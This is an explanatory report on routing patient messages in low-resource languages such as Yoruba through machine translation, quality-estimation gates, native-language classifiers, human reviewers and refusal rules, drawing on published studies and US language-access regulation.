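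The average gain was near zero partly because each total combined accuracy, fluency and completeness. With the pivot, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 67.1% in Kazakh and from 62.7% to 64.8% in Mongolian, while fluency fell slightly in both languages. Answers also became about 40% shorter. A clinic that only classifies messages doesn't need fluent replies, so the relevant figure is accuracy, where the pivot's gain is slightly larger than in the total.

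With 50 questions per language, differences of this size could be due to chance. Even so, the contrast with DeepSeek's 22.6-point gain in Yoruba shows that it would be unsafe to apply a rule for one low-resource language to another, or to keep the rule after replacing the model.

### Questions that depend on culture

Some messages depend on words that have no good English equivalent. Suppose a mother writes that she gave her newborn *agbo*, a Yoruba herbal remedy, and the translator renders it as "tea". A classifier working in English would probably miss the possible risk, but one that recognized the Yoruba word might catch it.

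Wu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Tam and colleagues and by Nyandwi and colleagues, as finding that working in the original language can do better than translating on culturally grounded tasks. Wu and colleagues' own results don't show this for low-resource languages. In Yoruba, the translated route scored 63.1% and the native route 40.7% on the Global-MMLU questions labelled culturally sensitive. On the remaining questions the scores were 64.4% and 47.0%, so translation's lead was larger on the culturally sensitive ones. In Chinese, the native route was ahead on both kinds of question, but by less than a percentage point.

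These findings may not conflict. A question from an English exam can depend on culture without depending on Yoruba culture, and translating it into English may then help the model use the relevant knowledge. Beibitkhan's test is better suited to checking this, since 20 of its 50 questions concern Kazakh or Mongolian culture, but the study doesn't report results for those questions separately. The clinic would learn more by collecting messages about local remedies, foods and customs and comparing the two routes on them.

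### Training a model to decide when to translate

Prompting a model to choose a route works poorly, but training it to choose may work better. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to call a translator. The model learned through reinforcement learning, making several attempts at each task and receiving a reward for success. The training covered 22 languages, including Yoruba, and tasks such as maths, question answering and summarisation.

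Before training, the model rarely used the translator in maths or question answering, even in low-resource languages. When rewarded only for correct answers, it learned to translate nearly everything, because the translator was good and translating rarely did harm. Adding a fixed penalty for each translation had the opposite effect, and on some tasks the model stopped translating in the languages where it most needed to.

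The researchers' solution was to charge for translation only when the model had shown it could manage without one. For each correct attempt in a group:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × relative translation cost, if at least K attempts without translation were correct

adjusted reward = reward, otherwise

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The relative cost compares each correct attempt with the other correct ones, so attempts with fewer translations gain and those with more lose. The threshold K keeps the model from learning to skip translation because of one lucky answer in Yoruba.

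The table shows the average reward in percent. The figures in brackets are translator use, as a share of the two calls allowed per question. The low-resource group contains 12 languages, including Yoruba and Hausa.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, high-resource | 64.3 (0.7%) | 64.3 (87.7%) | 65.7 (1.3%) | 65.3 (26.8%) |
| Maths, low-resource | 30.1 (7.3%) | 62.8 (92.7%) | 51.5 (27.8%) | 61.2 (55.6%) |
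| Question answering, high-resource | 82.3 (0.0%) | 82.3 (77.2%) | 82.0 (0.3%) | 80.7 (19.7%) |
| Question answering, low-resource | 49.3 (1.4%) | 76.0 (66.2%) | 48.7 (1.4%) | 74.5 (47.5%) |

With the conditional penalty, the model kept nearly all of the benefit of translation in low-resource languages while translating much less in high-resource ones. It also learned to almost never translate when it had to follow instructions about the form of a text, even in low-resource languages. On those tasks it did about as well as the version trained without a penalty. On nine languages absent from training, it kept 85% of the gain from unrestricted translation for low-resource maths and 94% for low-resource question answering.

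This approach has a practical advantage over the selector, because the model decides without first producing two complete answers. But to keep translation errors out of the experiment, Jayarao and colleagues chose a translator with 122 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model calling it. They also screened most of the translated test items with a round-trip test. No native speakers checked the results, although a language model audited the test set.

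The model therefore learned to recognise when it could not solve a task in the original language, but its training did little to teach it when a translation was bad. It might make the sensible choice to call the translator for the mother's Yoruba message, then accept "She has been feeding since last night" without checking it. A clinic with a weaker translator would have to repeat the training so that the rewards reflected that translator's mistakes, and would still need a separate check on each translation the model requested.

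## Automatic fallbacks: a stronger translator or a native-language classifier

When the gate rejects a translation, the clinic can retranslate the message with a stronger translation model and keep using the English classifier, or skip translation and run a classifier on the Yoruba message itself. Either option takes seconds and needs no nurse, but the second model may do poorly on the same messages as the first.

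### Sending the worst translations to a larger model

In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger translator as the fallback. Tower-v2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, translated every text in a test set. COMETKiwi scored the translations, and a Tower model with 70 billion parameters retranslated the texts with the lowest scores. The researchers varied the share of texts sent to the larger model.

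Professional translators rated both models' translations of 500 English texts into Spanish and Japanese. Once the larger model handled 30% to 50% of the texts, the ratings no longer differed significantly from those it received when it translated all of them. Each language had only one rater, and a test on 500 texts could miss a small difference. When MetricX scored the translations in all 11 directions, the larger model had to handle 50% to 60% of the texts.

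The method works because the larger model is often unnecessary. By MetricX's scores, it produced the better translation for only 43% of the texts. Those texts are hard to identify. Sending the larger model the texts to which the small model gave the lowest log-probability, or simply the longest or shortest ones, worked about as well as choosing at random. One possible reason is that many texts that make a small model uncertain are also hard for the larger one. Choosing texts by the human ratings themselves gave much better results than choosing them by COMETKiwi's scores.

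The saving depends on the size of the three models. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters and both translators write about the same amount, the cascade is cheaper than using the larger model for everything as long as the deferred share is below

break-even share = 1 − (small translator + estimator) / large translator

Translating every text with a 7-billion-parameter model and deferring only some to a 70-billion-parameter one saves computation as long as the share deferred stays below a break-even point. With the small version of COMETKiwi, which has 0.5 billion parameters, that point is 1 − 7.5/70, or 89%. With the 10.5-billion-parameter version, it is 75%. Deferring 40% of texts with the small version takes about 51% as much computation as using the larger translator throughout. Farinhas and colleagues also tried generating several translations with the smaller translator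 and keeping the one with the best score, but the cascade gave better quality for less computation.

### What the cascade leaves open

The clinic can't assume that the same cascade would work for its messages. Nine of the eleven directions were out of English and the other two were Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, so none tested translation into English. Most of the languages also have plenty of text available, and the human ratings covered only Spanish and Japanese.

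The cascade also had no fixed threshold because, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge, one is hard to set. Instead, it ranked a whole test set for each translation direction and deferred a chosen share. A message that arrives alone has no batch to rank it against. The clinic could use percentiles of past scores, but those don't reflect how good the translator is.

The study also assumes that the larger model is competent and the smaller one is not much worse. A model with ten times as many parameters may be no better at Yoruba if both learned from the same few texts. Training on the right language can matter more than size. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned mBART-50, a translation model for about 50 languages, to translate 132 languages into English. For the languages the original model did not cover, its average BLEU score rose from 3.6 to 19.1. However, Google Translate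 produced the non-English texts, so part of the gain may come from learning to translate Google's wording back into English.

Farinhas and colleagues wanted to match the larger model's quality at a lower cost, not to avoid dangerous mistakes. If the clinic can afford the better translator for every message, it should probably do that and have the gate check the output. If it can't, it should score the second translation too, because a low score on both suggests that neither is safe to use. It could also run the English classifier on both translations of a few hundred flagged messages and count how often the second translation fixes a wrong label and how often it makes a correct one wrong.

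### Translating first or classifying directly

The best-studied native-language classifiers are safety classifiers, or guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. The clinic can't use them to identify urgent messages, but they provide the best evidence on how the two routes compare.

X-Guard detects a text's language, translates the text into English with the fine-tuned mBART-50, and passes the translation to a 3-billion-parameter classifier. Upadhayay and Behzadan compared it with Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier, which worked directly on the original text. The table shows the share of texts that each system labelled correctly.

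| Language | Translate, then classify (X-Guard) | Classify directly (Llama Guard 3) |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

Neither route is consistently better. X-Guard has the better classifier in English, but it loses an average of 19 points in the other seven languages, while Llama Guard loses 13. French and Spanish did worst with translation, even though translators usually handle both well. This suggests a fault in X-Guard's translator, and a better one might put the translation route ahead. Across all 132 languages, X-Guard's accuracy was 70.4%, and Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to translation failures.

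A comparison is more informative when both routes use the same classifier. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) includes the results for one, although it doesn't present them that way. Its classifier had an F1 of 81.8% on a set of texts in Indian languages and 84.9% on English translations of those texts, so translation by itself gained about three points. Translation also gave access to a better English classifier, the larger one from *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which reached 91.4% on the same translations, a further gain of 6.5 points.

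The result can be the opposite for sequence labelling, where the task is to label individual words, such as the names in a sentence. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* found that a large multilingual encoder applied directly to the target language beat translation on this task. With translation, a program must also match each label to the right words in the original, and it can get this wrong even when the translation is perfect. A clinic avoids this problem if it wants one label per message, but it should test direct labelling first if it wants to extract the name or dose of a medicine.

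### Languages outside the training data

A native-language classifier for Yoruba has probably been trained on little or no labelled Yoruba. PolyGuard's 17 training languages, for example, include none from sub-Saharan Africa. Still, the published results for unseen languages look surprisingly good.

CREST starts from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra grouped the languages by how similarly XLM-R represents them and trained the classifier on 13 that cover every group. On 11 low-resource languages without safety training data, the larger CREST model's average F1 ranged from 82.6% for Icelandic to 86.3% for Javanese. It was 83.9% for Hausa and 86.3% for English.

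Other studies report similar results. *CultureGuard* (2025) found that a classifier did about as well on unseen languages as on those in its training data, and that adding training languages beyond the first four helped little. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores from 75% (Konkani) to 84% (Nepali) on user messages in unseen languages, but transfer was weaker for culture-specific expressions.

The CREST results are limited because the non-English test sets were machine-translated from English. A translated threat keeps the content of the English original and probably uses words the translation system often chooses, which a classifier trained on translations will have seen many times. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation limits both their training and test data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports 86.1% on PolyGuard's multilingual benchmark with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters,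 but that benchmark also consists of translations.

PolyGuard's results vary much more across outside test sets. On XSafety, its F1 fell from 72% in English to 35% in other languages. On separate sets of toxic posts, it caught 65% of the Ukrainian posts but only 46% of the Thai ones, even though its training data included Thai and not Ukrainian. The sets may differ in difficulty, but the result suggests that a classifier's list of supported languages is not a reliable basis for choosing it. The sets of posts contain only toxic text, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

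### False alarms on text by native speakers

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error on texts in 11 languages that native speakers had written or validated. The harmful texts were hateful statements without slurs or insults. The harmless ones shared words with hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The table shows some results for PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version, and a toxicity classifier built on XLM-R. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed.

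| Language | XLM-R classifier | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 52% / 40% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Dutch | 39% / 37% | 25% / 10% | 59% / 2% |
| Polish | 41% / 46% | 31% / 19% | 64% / 3% |
| Portuguese | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

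The XLM-R classifier did no worse on Dutch, Polish and Portuguese, which were not in its training data, than on English, mainly because it performed poorly in every language. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were good at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones in nine languages but were close to chance in Arabic and Hindi, even though PolyGuard had been trained on both. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a much higher average than a small version across the other nine languages but was barely better in Arabic and Hindi.

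The Hindi row also shows why a low false-alarm rate can mislead. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language because it flagged few texts of any kind, and it missed more than three quarters of the hateful ones. A clinic that counted only false alarms would think the classifier worked best in Hindi. The script is a likely cause, and Yoruba typed without tone marks could cause a similar problem.

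These figures overstate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use, because the harmless texts were deliberately confusing. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were also tested on hate speech, although they were designed to judge requests to a chatbot. Sabadin and colleagues include employees of a company that makes safety systems, but they tested only open models from other developers.

A native-language classifier, like an estimator, needs a separate threshold for each language. The XLM-R classifier's typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 was far above the typical score in one language and far below it in the other. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 labelled cases per language to have a good chance of detecting that one language's error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to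 detect a difference of five points. The clinic would need that many urgent messages per language to compare misses and that many routine ones to compare false alarms.

### What labelled messages add

Labelled data in the target language can help, but less reliably than one might expect. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to decide whether a sentence needs a citation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on English was up to 87% accurate on English test sentences translated into other languages, but 15 to 20 points less accurate on sentences from those languages' own Wikipedias.

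The table gives average accuracy on those natural sentences for five medium-resource languages, such as Ukrainian and Uzbek, and five low-resource ones, such as Armenian and Albanian. The averages are calculated from the study's results for each language.

| Training data | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 68.2% | 62.3% |
| English, then 500 examples in the target language | 71.1% | 64.4% |
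| Target language only, about 5,000 examples | 66.5% | 66.9% |

Even models trained on the target language fell well short of 87%, so most of the drop must come from the text itself rather than from a failure to transfer from English. A clinic that tests its classifier on translated English messages would likewise greatly overestimate how well it performs.

Five hundred examples added two or three points on average, but the gain varied widely. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 72.5% in Uzbek and fell by about a point in Macedonian. Fifty examples added only about a point. mBERT, an older and smaller encoder, gained more, including 11.5 points in Albanian. For the clinic, it makes sense to start with a classifier trained on English messages and then add the urgent and routine labels that nurses produce in their normal work.

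Training a classifier on data translated into the target language may work no better than training it on Hindi translations. Bansal and Mishra trained one version of CREST on Assamese translations of the English data and another on Hindi translations. On Assamese tests, the Assamese version had an F1 of 84.7% and the Hindi version had 83.9%. In the same comparison for Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than the Sindhi version.

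Prompting a general-purpose model avoids training, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the trained classifiers in most languages. The best prompted model averaged 59.4% on the low-resource languages. Stronger models have come out since, so the clinic should test a current one before ruling out prompting.

### When both routes fail on the same messages

A fallback can have a low error rate overall and still do poorly on the messages diverted to it. In the earlier example of Language A, the gate prevented 17 errors because the pivot would have misclassified 82 of the 260 diverted messages, while the fallback misclassified only 25% of them, or 65. Suppose instead that 25% is the fallback's error rate over all messages, and that it misclassifies 35% of the diverted ones because they are harder. It then makes 91 mistakes on them, so the gate adds nine errors. The clinic therefore has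 to measure the fallback on flagged messages, because a random sample would understate its error rate on them.

The quality estimator and the native-language classifier can both fail, even on a clear, well-spelled message, if their models were trained on the same material. InfoXLM, the encoder inside COMETKiwi, is a further-trained version of XLM-R, on which CREST is built. If XLM-R represents a language poorly, the estimator may flag the wrong messages and the classifier may then misread them. Labelled data may not fix this. In the citation study, both sizes of XLM-R scored 50% on Uzbek, no better than guessing, after training on Uzbek examples. Quaremba and colleagues tried many other training settings without success.

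Shared training data can have a similar effect. About three quarters of PolyGuard's training examples were machine translations, and NLLB-200 produced those in every language that an earlier version of Tower did not support. If NLLB-200 consistently mistranslates a symptom or a threat, a classifier trained on its output will learn the same error. A clinic or moderation service that also used NLLB-200 for inbound translation could then get the same mistake from both routes. Kumar and colleagues found that removing low-quality translations from the training data did not reliably improve the classifier, so filtering may not be enough to prevent this.

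Classifiers with different names may not be independent either. The PolyGuard model in Sabadin and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard and X-Guard's classifier all come from the Qwen family of language models, and the first two failed on the same two languages. The XLM-R classifier ranked texts in Latin-script Hindi better than either of them, though it was worse in most other languages. It was still too poor to use by itself, but a mediocre classifier can be a better fallback than a stronger one that shares the pivot's weaknesses.

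In Wu and colleagues' Yoruba results, both routes were wrong on 27% of questions, compared with about 23% if their errors had been independent. That overlap is fairly modest, given that the same model answered by both routes.

### What disagreement can add

If the clinic runs both routes on every message, it can compare their labels. With only two labels, urgent and routine, the routes disagree when exactly one of them is wrong and agree when both are wrong. The table shows two invented cases in which the pivot misclassifies 20% of messages and the native-language classifier misclassifies 30%.

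| Per 1,000 messages | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pivot is wrong | 140 | 50 |
| Only the native classifier is wrong | 240 | 150 |
| Both are wrong | 60 | 150 |
| The routes disagree | 380 | 200 |
| Errors when the routes agree | 60 of 620 (10%) | 150 of 800 (19%) |

Agreement between the routes halves the chance that the pivot's label is wrong if their errors are independent, but barely reduces it if they share errors. Shared errors would still look better to the clinic, because the routes would disagree about half as often as they would with independent errors. The clinic can only tell the two cases apart by labelling some of the messages on which the routes agree.

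Disagreement between the two routes also doesn't show which one is wrong. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen's guard model with human judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. The model and the human judges agreed on all 50 Korean examples but on only 70% of the 50 Swahili ones. The judges had read the Swahili responses in a Korean translation by GPT-5, so the mismatches could be errors by the classifier, the translator or both.

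Using the native classifier's label whenever the two routes disagree would give the same labels as using that classifier alone, with the same 30% error rate. The clinic needs some other reason to prefer one route, such as a low translation score. Running both routes on past messages would show how many labels such a rule changes, since diverting a message changes its label only when the routes disagree.

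Because missing an urgent message is worse than raising a false alarm, the clinic could also treat a message as urgent if either route marks it urgent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are urgent, and the pivot misses 20 of them while the native classifier misses 30. The pivot also marks 10% of the 900 routine messages urgent, and the native classifier marks 15%. Using the earlier losses of 20 for a missed urgent message and 1 for a false alarm, the pivot alone has a loss of 490. If the two routes' errors are independent, the combined rule misses six urgent messages and raises about 212 false alarms, for a loss of about 332. But if both routes miss the same 15 urgent messages and the number of false alarms stays the same, the loss is about 512, which is worse than using the pivot alone.

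For moderation services, running both routes also makes deliberate evasion somewhat harder, because a message has to get past both.

The clinic can track disagreement without labelling any messages, which is an advantage over most of the other signals. If the routes usually disagree on 12% of Yoruba messages and the figure rises to 20% after a translator update, something has probably got worse. A Yoruba speaker should then read a sample of the new disagreements before the clinic relies on either route.

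## Human review and refusal

When neither a second translator nor a native-language classifier is good enough, the clinic can send a flagged message to a person or decline to answer it. A Yoruba-speaking nurse could review the message, but many clinics won't have one on duty. An English speaker who can't read the Yoruba may then have to decide.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 English-speaking physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a translated instruction to a patient leaving an emergency department. The researchers deliberately chose 28 difficult sentences from six real discharge notes and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated nine as a moderate clinical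 risk or worse, one of them life-threatening.

Each physician judged all the sentences without help, then judged them again with one kind of feedback. Thirty-five physicians saw a back-translation into English by Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a label derived from a COMET-QE score. The researchers had picked the cut-offs between labels using 125 other sentences that a bilingual physician had rated. The table compares the labels with the bilingual physicians' judgments.

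| Label: how much meaning the translation keeps | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Most of it | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of it | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An automatic gate that accepted only the top label would have let through two of the nine risky translations and diverted five of the 15 adequate ones. If it had also accepted the middle label, it would have let through seven of the nine.

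To measure the physicians' decisions, the researchers combined correctness with confidence, which each physician rated from 1 to 5:

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/S) × Σ (± confidence / 5)

S is the number of sentences, and the sign is positive for a correct decision and negative for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. With the quality estimation labels, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale where 100 means always right and fully confident. With back-translation, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. By this measure, quality estimation improved appropriate reliance, meaning the use of good translations and rejection of bad ones.

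However, back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous translations. The next table shows, for some of the sentences, the share of each group that decided correctly.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
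| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The two results are consistent because the label group did better on adequate translations and the back-translation group did better on inadequate ones. Back-translation's false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in a test where nearly half of the translations were inadequate. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, which found potentially harmful errors in 8% of sentences when Google Translate translated discharge instructions into Chinese, and in 2% for Spanish. At those rates, most translations a physician sees are good, so she has more chances to wrongly reject a good translation than to accept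 a bad one.

Even with harmful errors in only 8% of sentences, a ten-sentence instruction sheet in Chinese would have about a 57% chance of containing at least one, if errors were independent. The clinic should therefore not judge a reply by how good most of its sentences are.

The physicians had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), so staff given a choice would probably pick the labels, even though they miss more of the dangerous errors. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two. At the clinic, a nurse could read the back-translation of every flagged outgoing reply and hold any whose meaning has changed, whatever the score.

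The experiment covered one language and an estimator from 2021. The physicians were also told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to ignore legal risk. They might have been more cautious if the translation had been the patient's only information.

### Confidence and over-reliance

A back-translation can also make people more confident in a translation without improving it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) had 52 English speakers use machine translation to write requests in Czech or Estonian, such as a note to a hotel, for web forms. Participants typed in English, saw the translation and could reword their English as often as they liked. In some trials they also saw a back-translation, highlights on words likely to cause errors, or suggested paraphrases. Native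 speakers later rated the results.

Back-translation raised confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on quality. The effects of rewording may explain why. When back-translation was the only aid, rewording made the translation on average 0.33 points more faithful to the English, but the new English was 0.24 points further from the original request. For example, one participant changed "has expired" to "out of date", and the Czech translation got worse. Across all trials, the correlation between confidence and overall quality was only 0.14.

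The highlights didn't help either. They came from a small classifier that used the translation model's log-probabilities, and its F1 for detecting wrong words was only between 14% and 37%, so we can't conclude much about how highlights from a better detector would do. The study doesn't contradict the one with physicians, because the physicians only had to accept or withhold a translation, while these participants had to improve one in a language they couldn't read.

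Over-reliance means following a system's output or advice when it is wrong. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, measured it with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant decided whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided once unaided and once with one of four kinds of feedback.

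One group saw error highlights from xCOMET, a second read a short assessment by Llama 3 70B, and a third saw a back-translation by Google Translate. The fourth saw a table of AskQE questions with answers from the English source and from the back-translation, which they compared themselves.

| Feedback | Final decision correct | Changed from right to wrong | Started wrong and stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
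| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every kind of feedback except error highlights significantly improved accuracy. Back-translation gave the largest gain over unaided decisions and the question table gave the best final accuracy, but the difference between the two was not significant. Highlights on Spanish words are of little use to someone who can't read Spanish. The written assessment misled people most often, yet participants rated it just as helpful as the back-translation and the question table. A clinic should therefore test its review screen by counting wrong decisions, because asking staff which version they like could favour the wrong one.

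Even with the best feedback, nearly a quarter of decisions were wrong. With every kind of feedback except the written assessment, participants were significantly worse at recognising bad translations than good ones. Suppose a gate flags 260 of the clinic's Yoruba replies, 140 of which are badly translated. An English-speaking reviewer who was right 76.5% of the time on both good and bad translations would release about 33 bad replies and hold back about 28 good ones. The actual number of bad replies released would probably be higher.

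The test was also easier than real work in that the researchers kept only the 20 examples on which five bilingual annotators agreed most clearly about whether the translation was safe. Across all the examples, the annotators agreed only moderately.

### Reviewers who read one language or two

These three experiments tested translation out of English, where the reviewer knows what the text is supposed to say. An English-speaking nurse reviewing an incoming message can read only the English translation, so a back-translation into Yoruba wouldn't help her. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that their own back-translation feedback wouldn't suit readers who know only the target language.

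A monolingual reviewer would have little chance of catching the error in "She has been feeding since last night", because nothing in the sentence marks it as a mistranslation. Oksanen cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong output more than disfluent output. For incoming messages, the reviewer is therefore likely to miss fluent mistranslations, just as an estimator that looks mainly at the English would.

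A bilingual nurse can read the Yoruba and decide whether the message is urgent without reviewing the translation, which also avoids any mistake by the English classifier. Showing her the original first would be sensible, because the English or the classifier's label could influence her reading. If the clinic wants ratings of the translation to improve its gate, she can add them after dealing with the message.

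### Too few translators

Bilingual reviewers are scarce even for large European languages. According to Oksanen, a manufacturer that publishes a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers and rarely has them. The international standard for such manuals recommends reviewers who are native speakers of the target language, fluent in the source language and familiar with the product. For the clinic, this would be a native Yoruba speaker with good English and medical knowledge. For a smaller language, there may be only one such person within reach, or none.

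A shortage of reviewers delays answers. If the clinic's only Yoruba-speaking nurse works eight hours a day and messages arrive evenly around the clock, two thirds of them arrive while she is away and wait eight hours on average, and up to 16. For a nine-day-old baby who has stopped feeding, the wait could do as much harm as the mistranslation. If half of a fallback's answers come too late, at most half are useful, even if 95% are correct.

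The clinic can reduce the harm by treating a flagged message as urgent until someone has read it. An English-speaking nurse could then phone the mother with an interpreter on the line. This costs more per message than a text reply, and the deferral rule should account for both that cost and the delay.

Professional translation offers some guidance on how to use a limited number of human reviewers. Translators often post-edit, correcting machine output instead of translating from scratch, and a quality score can help decide which segments they look at first. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Stewart and colleagues as evidence that quality estimation can successfully guide this kind of work.

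That success only partly carries over to the clinic. A post-editor reads both languages, so she only loses a little time when a good segment gets a low score. But a workflow that publishes high-scoring segments unread has the same false accepts as any other gate. Scores are safer for deciding what to review first than for deciding what nobody will read. Even a weak estimator can help set that order. With the correlation of 0.4 used earlier, a nurse who read the lowest-scoring fifth of messages would find more than twice as many unfit translations as one who read the same number at random.

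Flagging more translations doesn't necessarily improve safety, because reviewers also have to spend time on the false alarms. Oksanen trained a model to compare machinery manuals with their translations and report differences. It found most of the errors planted in the test manuals, but most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false, often because the same meaning is worded differently in Finnish. A nurse who keeps finding nothing wrong in flagged messages will probably start to read them less carefully.

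### The rule in the United States

In some settings, the law requires human review whatever the score. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including on the basis of national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation under it, published in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation in any of three situations:

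- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The rule makes no exception for a translation with a high quality score, so an American clinic could use a gate to decide which critical texts the translator reviews first, but not which ones she skips. Having an English-speaking doctor read a back-translation would not satisfy the rule. A bilingual nurse might not satisfy it either, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does not consider staff members' own claims of proficiency sufficient, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*.

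The regulation also requires language help to be free, accurate and timely. Accuracy and timeliness can conflict when the only qualified translator is unavailable. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, HHS asks in its letter for review "as soon as practicable", which leaves some room for judgment but still requires the review.

The regulation doesn't mention classifiers that sort incoming messages before anyone reads them, so how the rule applies to them is less clear. A message about a newborn who isn't feeding surely counts as one where accuracy is essential, so a cautious clinic would have a qualified person read every message and use the English label only to order the queue.

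HHS first proposed the requirement in 2022. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the department had reviewed the research and concluded that error rates in all the studies were too high for real use. Machine translation has improved since then, so that evidence is dated, though more for Spanish than for languages with little training text. The dangerous errors that remain are the hardest for staff to notice, which is a good reason to keep the rule.

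The requirement for human review was still in force in the version of the regulations dated 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but according to an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026), the decision voided only provisions on gender identity.

KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new HHS rule that removes disparate impact as a test under Title VI, the federal civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The rule may make it harder to bring a Title VI complaint about, for example, a gate that turns away Yoruba speakers more often than Spanish speakers.

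### When no answer is safer

If no reliable route is available, the clinic can refuse to answer. A refusal is safest when the answer would reassure someone who needs help and the person has somewhere else to turn. If the English classifier marks a badly translated message urgent, the clinic can usually tell the mother to come in, since a mistake would only mean a wasted journey. A doubtful translation that the classifier marks routine is harder to handle.

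Take the earlier losses of 20 for missing an urgent message and 1 for bothering someone with a routine one. Let p be the chance that the message is really urgent, and r the share of parents with urgent messages who get help in time after a refusal. Assume that those who don't get help fare as badly as if the clinic had told them to wait. The expected losses are

answering = 20 × p

refusing = 20 × p × (1 − r) + 1 × (1 − p)

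Refusing is better when p, the chance of urgency, is greater than 1 / (1 + 20r), where r is the share of parents who get help after a refusal. If 90% get help, the clinic should refuse when p is above about 5%. If 20% do, it should refuse when p is above 20%. If nobody does, refusing can't be better than answering, however bad the translation.

The assumption probably makes refusal look slightly worse than it is. A mother who gets no useful answer may still go to hospital, but one who reads that her baby is fine may stay at home. Even so, a clinic can improve its refusals more by making help easier to reach than by adjusting the threshold.

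### Who gets refused

False rejects are likely to affect speakers of low-resource languages most, partly because estimators tend to give lower scores to good translations in those languages. In the example with two gates, the gate flagged 15% of well-translated messages in Language A and 30% in Language B. If the system refuses every flagged message, and each message is flagged independently, a parent who sends five well-translated messages has a 56% chance of at least one refusal in Language A and an 83% chance in Language B.

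Some people would bear much more of the burden. A mother who writes in a regional dialect, leaves out Yoruba tone marks or mixes in English may get a low score every time because of how she writes. The average for Yoruba would not show this if most users write standard Yoruba. To find such groups, the clinic would need to compare false-reject rates by dialect and writing style, using messages whose translations a Yoruba speaker has judged to be good.

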